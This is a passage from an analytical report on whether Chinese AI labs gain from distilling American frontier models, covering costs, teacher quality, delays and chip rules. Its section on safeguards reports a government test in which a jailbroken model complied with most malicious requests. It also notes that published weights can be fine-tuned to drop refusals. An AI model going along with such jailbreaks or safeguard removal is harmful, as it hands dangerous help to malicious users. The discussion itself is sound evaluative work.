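The distilled model did much better, although the other made more than 5 million attempts. But DeepSeek first had to train R1, a far larger model, by reinforcement learning. Distillation passed on the results of that training cheaply but couldn't have replaced it. The comparison also leaves out the reinforcement learning that a laboratory would normally give the distilled model next. Guo and colleagues expected this to improve the model substantially.

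The results still depended on the student model. Trained on the same examples, Qwen models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion weights scored 28.9%, 55.5%, 69.7% and 72.6% on the AIME. The smallest scored higher than GPT-4o on that test, where GPT-4o got 9.3%, but scored lower than it on science questions and programming. About half of the training examples were mathematics.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed how few examples a strong student model may need. They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking solve 59,029 questions, removed those that were too easy for two Qwen models, and picked 1,000 hard and varied ones. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on Gemini's solutions to these took 26 minutes on 16 chips and raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 8 problems out of 30 to 15. When the researchers also made it keep working by adding "Wait" whenever it was about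 to stop, it solved 17, compared with Gemini's 18.

The thirty-problem test is small, but the student also improved on a 500-problem mathematics set, from 84.0% to 92.6%, and on GPQA Diamond, from 49.0% to 56.6%. Training on all 59,000 examples added little, while training on 1,000 chosen at random gave much worse results. Nearly half of Gemini's solutions in the final set were wrong, so the student must have learned something about how to approach a problem and not just the answers.

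*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) interprets this result as showing that the ability to reason was already latent in the pre-trained weights. If so, Gudibande and colleagues were right about where ability comes from but underestimated how much of it good examples could bring out. A distiller would also gain a lot early and much less from each further batch, at least in a subject the student model already knows.

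### How much does the teacher matter?

*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares training on frontier models' reasoning with training on answers alone. A Llama model with 3 billion weights initially scored 0.76% on the school math problems in GSM8K. Training on questions and answers raised this to 3.43%, while training on reasoning raised it to 52–55%. The starting score may be so low because the model failed to present its answers properly, but training on question-and-answer pairs should have corrected that too. On the harder MATH problems, the students reached only 12–16%. The reasoning came from the summaries that commercial providers show users, so hiding the full traces doesn't remove all their value to a distiller.

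The strongest model often isn't the best teacher. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better* (2026), Alibaba's QwQ-32B often taught students better than models with 235 and 671 billion weights did. R1 was often a poor teacher for a 3-billion-weight Qwen model, perhaps because R1's reasoning was too hard to follow. Teachers from an unfamiliar model family, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, also tended to do worse.

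Experiments on pre-training also suggest that a stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student. Song and Zheng describe a study in which, with the student's size and data fixed, improving the teacher helped the student at first and then made it worse. *Strong Teacher Not Needed* (2026) even found that a weaker teacher can improve a stronger student. But these results may not apply to the late stages of training, where a developer would use Claude's answers. In *Ministral 3* (2026), the French company Mistral reports that its stronger teacher was worse for pre-training but better for the training that followed.

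Distilling Claude helps a laboratory only to the extent that Claude is a better teacher than the best model it could use with permission. That advantage is sometimes very small. In *Probing to Refine* (2026), students of the open-weight Llama 3 70B typically came within 1–2% of students of Google's closed Gemini 1.5 Pro. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that an improved version of s1 used R1's reasoning instead of Gemini's. Both examples mostly involve mathematics and short reasoning problems, where open models were already strong. The advantage could be much larger for long programming tasks, which is what Alibaba and MiniMax allegedly wanted from Claude.

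### What 16 million exchanges could buy

Anthropic's first accusation, in February 2026, covered 16 million exchanges but gave no token counts. At an assumed 2,000 tokens per exchange, the total is 32 billion. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs*, a plausible range for long programming sessions. The table prices the total under each assumption at an assumed $25 per million output tokens and compares it with the 4.3 billion tokens in R1's fine-tuning set, which DeepSeek also used to distil R1 into the Qwen models.

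| Exchanges | Tokens each | Total tokens | Compared with R1's set | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million, three companies | 2,000 | 32 billion | 7.4 times | $800,000 |
| 16 million, three companies | 25,000 | 400 billion | 93 times | $10 million |
| 150,000, DeepSeek only | 2,000 | 0.3 billion | 7% | $7,500 |
| 150,000, DeepSeek only | 25,000 | 3.75 billion | 87% | $94,000 |

Thirty-two billion tokens is only about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to pre-train V3, but fine-tuning needs far less text than pre-training. The 4.3 billion tokens from R1 were enough to greatly improve a Qwen model. Lambert's team fine-tuned an open model, Olmo 3, on 20 billion tokens, and he thinks ten times as many would be reasonable. By volume, the three companies together could have collected enough to improve their models noticeably.

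Rivals may have ended up with much less usable text than they collected. Lambert says most distillation uses a lot of a model's output to clean up existing data and produce a small amount of good training text. Training on answers from a new teacher model can also make the student model worse, and finding out why takes research.

The $800,000 cost is harder to interpret, because a company would also pay for the text it sends, while shared subscriptions could make the answers much cheaper. Still, it is more than the $294,000 of computing that DeepSeek reported for turning V3-Base into R1, so a company with plenty of chips might save little by distilling. Lambert thinks distilling attracts Chinese laboratories mainly because they can't get enough chips, and buying answers lets them use someone else's.

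### Were DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter?

Lambert called DeepSeek's share of the traffic negligible and suspected that a small team was running an experiment. The number of exchanges alone doesn't prove this. It is 150 times the number of examples in s1, and if the exchanges were long, they could have filled most of a fine-tuning set like R1's.

The 150,000 exchanges with Claude would go further still if DeepSeek used Claude as a grader, as Anthropic alleges. For R1, DeepSeek trained a helpfulness judge on 66,000 pairs of answers and a safety judge on 106,000 labelled responses. It had V3 compare each helpfulness pair four times, and at that rate the exchanges could have covered 37,500 pairs. Alternatively, they could have labelled every safety response once, with 44,000 left over.

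I would not stretch that into a claim that they mattered to DeepSeek's general reasoning, where Lambert is probably right.

DeepSeek has had its own reasoning model since January 2025, so it had already made the large early gains that a few thousand examples can bring. The February count also matters less now that Anthropic has attributed another 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek, which would be about 24 billion tokens at 2,000 tokens per exchange.

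### Core or supplement?

The NSA, CISA and FBI say distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and gives them much shorter development times and lower costs. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, one US official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

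Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important. He argues that a teacher model's reasoning gives the student a start, but reinforcement learning accounts for a growing share of the final performance. Most of the computing power goes into generating the student's own attempts, which a lab can't replace with text from Claude.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, makes a similar case from experience. The hard parts of reinforcement learning are building varied tasks that a model can't cheat on, checking answers reliably and keeping large training runs stable. A laboratory without a teacher model could have its own model attempt each problem many times, then fine-tune it on the correct attempts, which works but uses more computing power. It could also pay experts to write out solutions, as American laboratories do through companies such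 as Scale, Surge and Mercor. In the developer's view, Chinese laboratories prefer to distil mainly because models are cheaper and less trouble than people.

This argument is strongest for skills that a computer can check. It is weaker when a laboratory needs a model to write the tasks or grade the attempts, as Anthropic says Chinese laboratories had Claude do. In those cases, American models may contribute to the reinforcement learning itself.

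Lambert does think a stronger teacher could help a lot in one case, when a laboratory moves into a subject where it has little data and American models are far ahead. His example is CritPt, a set of physics research problems. He thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have influenced Kimi K3 or Zhipu's GLM-5.2 but could help later models.

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) list distillation as one source of progress alongside smuggled chips, purchased training tasks, espionage and everyday use of American models. They think its influence is "plausibly significant" and single it out partly because it is easier to fix than the others. Interconnected's *why do some chinese ai labs distill* predicts that losing access to distillation would be a temporary setback, worst for independent laboratories. Large companies have other data,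 such as ByteDance's videos.

Lambert's team and Zyphra use other models' outputs in their own work, so they have an interest in the outcome, as the American accusers do. Only the Chinese developers could establish how much distillation contributed, by retraining a model without the American outputs. Until one does, distillation seems better described as a "supplement" than as the "core" for a laboratory with a strong base model and its own reinforcement learning. For a weaker laboratory, or a new skill, it could account for most of the improvement.

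### Can a student pass its teacher?

Gudibande and colleagues thought the teacher's abilities set a rough upper limit on an imitator's. This is reasonable if the student copies everything, including mistakes, but the limit may not hold if the developer can check the teacher's answers and keep only the good ones.

R1 solved AIME problems on an average of 79.8% of its attempts, but with 64 attempts per problem it got at least one right answer on 90.0% of them. A developer could train a student model on those right answers, including correct solutions to problems R1 usually gets wrong. The student still couldn't learn from R1 how to solve the remaining 10%.

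While developing R1, DeepSeek took R1-Zero's correct solutions, used V3 to tidy them up, and fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand of the results. The new model solved 23.2% of the hard programming problems in LiveCodeBench, compared with R1-Zero's 17.1%, though it did worse on AIME mathematics. Reinforcement learning then raised its score on the hard programming problems to 30.4%.

That second step is the more important way for a student to surpass its teacher, because a checker can reward a solution that the teacher never found. A student can also learn programming from one model and mathematics from another, and end up better overall than either. Lambert points to a likely example at Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus. He attributes Sonnet's lead largely to good distillation from Opus inside the company.

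Even so, distillation doesn't make it easy to overtake the frontier. The teacher's owner can use the same methods, has the model's full reasoning and output probabilities, and may have a stronger unreleased model to learn from. Guo and colleagues concluded that going further would probably take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

### Do safeguards carry over?

Distillation can transfer some safety behavior. As Gudibande and colleagues trained their models on more of ChatGPT's conversations, the models produced less toxic text because they learned to decline requests the way ChatGPT did. But avoiding offensive language is much easier than resisting someone determined to get dangerous instructions.

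A student model learns to refuse only if its training examples contain refusals. A laboratory that collects solutions to programming problems will get few refusals and will probably discard them as failed answers. Distillation also can't copy the separate programs that providers use to screen requests, which stay on the provider's servers and can't be passed on through text.

Just Security says that extracted capabilities reach the Chinese military "stripped of safety and security constraints", but cites no test that compares a distilled model with the model it was distilled from. Tests of Chinese open-weight models give only indirect evidence. DeepSeek checked R1 on six public sets of safety questions, taking the scores for four of them from HELM, an independent testing platform at Stanford. R1 did about as well as other frontier models on most of the sets but much worse on HarmBench, partly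 because it wrote out copyrighted song lyrics on request.

DeepSeek's own service also searches conversations for risky keywords and has V3 review those that contain them. This filter made the service considerably safer, especially against attempts to trick the model. People who download R1's weights don't get the filter unless they build one, as DeepSeek advises.

A US government test was less favourable. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that R1's May 2025 update complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

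That is a serious weakness, but distillation may not have caused it. DeepSeek trained R1 with its own safety judge, so worse safety training could explain the result. A proper test would fine-tune the same student on the same teacher's answers with and without refusals, then attack both versions. Sokhansanj wants CAISI to study this question and whether open-weight models already provide the same dangerous abilities.

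How much distillation adds matters less once a developer publishes the model's weights. Anyone who downloads them can fine-tune the model to stop refusing requests, whether it learned to refuse from Claude's outputs or from its own developer's training.

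## Have the limits slowed the spread of capabilities?

The limits have probably slowed the spread of capabilities a little, but only since the autumn of 2026. The evidence is thin. Unnamed people told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation had delayed work at Zhipu and Moonshot. Before that autumn, the providers' terms, account bans and public accusations had not visibly widened the gap between Chinese models and the frontier.

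### Two companies behind schedule

Reuters published the most direct evidence on 26 November 2026. Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so, according to the Reuters story carried by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) relays what Reuters learned about Moonshot. The statements differ in how many people support them and in the causes given.

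| Statement | Unnamed sources | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu planned GLM-5.5 for November and is late | Two | |
| The delay is partly due to better safeguards against distillation | One of those two | Safeguards |
| GLM-5.5 could slip from the end of the year to early 2027 or later | The same person | US chip rule |
| Safeguards have slowed Moonshot's work | One | Safeguards |
| Moonshot's major releases could come a year or more apart, instead of six months | Number not given | Losing all overseas computing power |

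So for each company, the claim that safeguards caused a delay depends on one person. That person may well be right, since people who work on a model would notice if they lost a source of training text. But someone close to Zhipu might prefer to blame American companies for a missed deadline. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as Zhipu's latest release, and a model that much larger could easily be late for other reasons.

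A day earlier, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described the same pressure from both the US government and American AI companies. The two outlets may have spoken to some of the same people, so this is weak confirmation. The timing at least fits, because Zhou dates Anthropic's stricter rules on saved reasoning to October.

Moonshot's response shows a limit to what any one provider can achieve. According to Reuters, the company has begun distilling models from Google and Meta, whose latest releases the source called attractive substitutes. If distilling them works nearly as well as distilling Claude and GPT, Moonshot has lost little besides the time spent switching.

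### The chip rule

A US rule that took effect on 19 November gives Chinese companies a second reason to release models late. They had been renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, which let them use the chips without importing them. According to a law firm's summary cited in Cornelißen (2026), *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, anyone supplying US chips to a data centre abroad now needs a licence if the centre provides companies from China and other embargoed countries with more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 330 of its newer B200s.

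The dates help separate the effect of safeguards from that of the chip rule. The person who spoke about GLM-5.5 said Zhipu had hoped to finish training and release it by the end of the year, until the new chip rule threatened to delay it into 2027. Safeguards could therefore have caused some of the delay from November to December, while any further delay would be mainly due to the chip rule.

Moonshot's forecast assumes that the company loses all its overseas computing power, in which case Kimi K4 would arrive around mid-2027. The forecast has nothing to do with distillation. Moonshot is especially vulnerable to losing overseas computing power because it trains its models on computers it rents abroad, and Cornelißen cites a report that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for Kimi K3. But a complete loss is the worst case. Moonshot is trying to rent more capacity in Europe and plans to approach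 Chinese chip makers. Zhipu has already switched on part of its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips.

### Are open-weight models falling further behind?

If the limits were working, Chinese models should take longer to reach the level of the best American ones. Most of the leading Chinese models have open weights, so estimates of the gap between open-weight and closed models are a reasonable guide to how long they take.

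Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days between the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well as a given open-weight model and the day that open-weight model's weights became public. The scores come from an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis that is designed for comparisons over time.

| Open-weight model | Weights released | Days behind at release |
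|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon's Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 175 |

The lag for these Chinese models halved between R1 and K3.1 Pro. During that time Anthropic barred Chinese-owned companies, providers closed thousands of accounts and US officials accused several laboratories by name. Those measures didn't stop the lag from shrinking, though it might have shrunk faster without them.

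K3.1 Pro is weaker evidence about the newest safeguards, because Moonshot had probably collected most of the model's training text before October. The lag also grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. It had reached 93 days by 3 December, and would reach 302 if nobody beat K3.1 Pro until the end of June 2027. That is unlikely, because Moonshot and every other open-weight developer would have to stall.

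Zhipu released a stopgap model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. It has 750 billion parameters, and Zhipu says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If that is true, Zhipu's customers already have much of the capability that GLM-5.5 was supposed to offer, despite that model's delay. Ten days later, though, Raschka still ranked K3.1 Pro as the strongest open-weight model.

Other estimates from before the October safeguards put the gap at several months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average of about four months from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and says the gap on 1 September was smaller than that average. Mozilla's own estimate, 4.4 months, uses the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. For closed models, this length doubles about every 5.5 months, so a lead of 4.4 months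 means they can handle tasks

$$2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74$$

times as long. A closed model that manages 12-hour tasks would then compete with an open one that manages seven-hour tasks. Open models were improving faster, doubling every 3.9 months, and would close the gap in about 11 months if both trends continued.

Mahmood cites an older Epoch estimate of seven months, but that estimate compares Chinese models with American ones, so the difference between seven and four months isn't a trend.

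None of these estimates can account for the closed companies' unreleased models. Raschka points out that these companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

### Hacking skills

The average gap can hide large differences between skills. In the foreword to their November report, the chairmen of the two House committees write that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind, particularly in cybersecurity. They cite an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks on its own about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

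This suggests that guarding the teacher model may not prevent a skill from spreading. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview by September, and says Zhipu gave up trying to get hacking skills from Claude Fable 5. Yet Zhipu apparently reached a similar level within months. It did use other models with weaker safeguards, so distillation may still have helped, and it might have reached that level sooner with Mythos as a teacher. But keeping the best teacher out of reach delayed Zhipu by five months at most.

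### The routes that remain

A laboratory that loses its accounts can buy other people's conversations, as SenseTime did. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, suggests that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, while such purchases remain hard to catch. Bought conversations have two drawbacks: they cover whatever the original users happened to ask, and they lack the hidden reasoning. Chinese companies are still investing in ways to use them. International Business Times' *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (2026) describes both software that automates distillation and specialist workers who prepare the results for training.

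Distilling an open-weight model is even easier, and often lawful. In early December, a laboratory distilling K3.1 Pro would have been learning from a model about three months behind the best closed one, a gap that hardly matters to a weak laboratory. Moonshot can't benefit in the same way, because no open-weight model is better than its own. Limits on distilling closed models should therefore hurt the leading Chinese laboratories more than the weaker ones.

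Laboratories that are behind can also learn from the leaders. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, credits China's open ecosystem with keeping its laboratories near the frontier despite their shortage of computing power. Most of these laboratories publish their models' weights, and developers had made over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models by March. There is little public evidence of how often Chinese companies train on each other's outputs, but nothing technical prevents it.

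One successful distillation campaign can spread capabilities to many laboratories. Suppose seven laboratories try to distill Claude and Anthropic has an 80% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. The chance of stopping all seven is $0.8^7$, or about 21%. If one campaign produces a good model and its developer publishes the weights, the other laboratories can copy what that model learned without sending Anthropic any requests.

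Laboratories can also buy training data produced by people instead of distilling models. China's top six AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year on American data companies, according to a Forbes report cited in *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026). The four named suppliers, Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing, also serve American AI companies and the Pentagon. None responded to King's request for comment. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, wants such companies to stop working for Chinese laboratories if they want government contracts.

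Even if the exchanges were long, the 16 million in Anthropic's first accusation would have cost about $10 million, far less than $500 million. The House committees combined extraction and data supplied by American firms in a single finding, but the more a laboratory learns from material it buys openly, the less of its progress the committees can attribute to extraction, and the less it would lose if extraction stopped.

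### Followers and leaders

The limits restrict companies that want to learn from someone else's model. They don't restrict OpenAI or Anthropic from distilling their own.

The limits may constrain American followers more than Chinese ones. A company in California that OpenAI could easily sue has good reason to obey the terms, while a laboratory in Beijing that buys access under false names has already decided to ignore them. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, almost twice as far behind as K3.1 Pro. That gap has many other possible explanations, including how much each company chose to spend, and nobody has shown that the training bans contributed to it.

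The limits may protect the leaders' income. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that hardly anyone used R1 for economically valuable work, but that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the programming and agentic tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. If such models stay close to the frontier at a fraction of the price, the leaders' profit margins could collapse. In September, Mozilla put the best open model's price at 60% of the closed leader's. The American companies Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere have already adopted Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

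That income pays for the next frontier model. If the limits preserve it, the leading developers can move faster, which widens the gap without slowing anyone else. Suppose that without strict limits, a closed model reaches some dangerous level of skill in January and an open-weight model follows in May. With strict limits, the closed model might reach that level the previous December and the open-weight model in June. The gap has grown from four months to six, but the skill has become freely available only one month later. Someone worried about misuse should count only that one-month delay, though the two-month increase in the gap might matter to someone worried about competition with China.

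### Do chip controls and distillation limits reinforce each other?

Anthropic argues that chip controls do slow the spread of capabilities. It says people are wrong to take rapid Chinese progress as evidence that the controls have failed, because that progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Anthropic adds that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips, so restricting chips limits both ordinary training and distillation.

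An invented example shows how the two could combine. Suppose a new model takes three months of engineering and three months of computing. The laboratory needs 50% more computing without a teacher model's answers, and any given amount of computing takes twice as long with half as many chips.

| | Months of computing | Total months | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 3 | 6 | |
| No teacher | 4.5 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
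| Half the chips | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Both | 9 | 12 | 6 |

Together the limits cause a delay of six months, more than the 4.5 months their separate delays add up to, because the laboratory needs chips more when it can't buy the teacher's answers and needs those answers more when it is short of chips. This part of Anthropic's case seems sound, as long as the teacher saves that much computing and the laboratory can't find another teacher.

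The claim that distillation needs many advanced chips is weaker, because the provider's own chips generate the answers and training on them takes relatively little computing. On 750 chips, the new rule's threshold, the computing that turned V3-Base into R1 would take about eight days and pre-training V3 would take about five months, assuming the chips are H100s and run no faster than DeepSeek's H800s. Both times would be longer for a current flagship, which is larger and goes through much more reinforcement learning, but a chip limit would still restrict pre-training far more than fine-tuning on another model's answers.

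Chip controls also make distillation more attractive to companies short of chips, so the controls Anthropic supports may have caused some of the distillation it complains of. Restrictions also encourage substitutes. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) said the restrictions reduce access in the short term but give Beijing another reason to speed up development of its own advanced chips. Laboratories cut off from American models could likewise spend more on human experts and their own reinforcement learning.

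### What a sound before-and-after test would need

Comparing Chinese models before and after October 2026 would not be enough, because the chip rule arrived a few weeks later. A better test would compare laboratories that relied on distillation with similar ones that didn't but lost access to the same chips. If $L$ is the average lag behind the frontier, the effect of the safeguards is

$$(L_{\text{after}} - L_{\text{before}})_{\text{distillers}} - (L_{\text{after}} - L_{\text{before}})_{\text{others}}$$

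If the distillers' lag rose from 90 to 130 days and the others' from 150 to 175, the chip rule and everything else that affected both groups would account for 25 days of the distillers' 40-day increase, and the safeguards would account for the other 15.

Finding the second group would be difficult, since US companies and officials have accused most of the leading Chinese developers of distillation. A researcher could instead compare progress on different skills within one company. A shortage of chips should slow progress on almost everything, while losing access to Claude should mainly slow progress on the skills the company was copying from it, such as long programming tasks.

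The scores would have to be comparable over several years. Cloutier and colleagues warn against applying one fixed set of tests to every model, because each test suits the period when it was written. Once the best models get nearly everything right on an old test, the models behind them appear to catch up even if they haven't. The researcher would also need private questions, in case distilled models do better on familiar tests than in real work.

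It would help to know how many answers each laboratory still obtained after the safeguards took effect. Providers can count only what they detect, so a drop in Anthropic's figures could mean that distillation had fallen or that distillers had become better at hiding it.

The largest obstacle to detecting a slowdown is the small number of models. The five lags in Raschka's comparison have a standard deviation of about 46 days. With that much variation, reliably detecting a 30-day change in the average lag would take roughly 37 major releases before the safeguards and 37 after. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists only four key open-weight releases between January and October 2026: GLM-5, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. At that pace, it would take more than seven years to collect the 37 releases after the safeguards.
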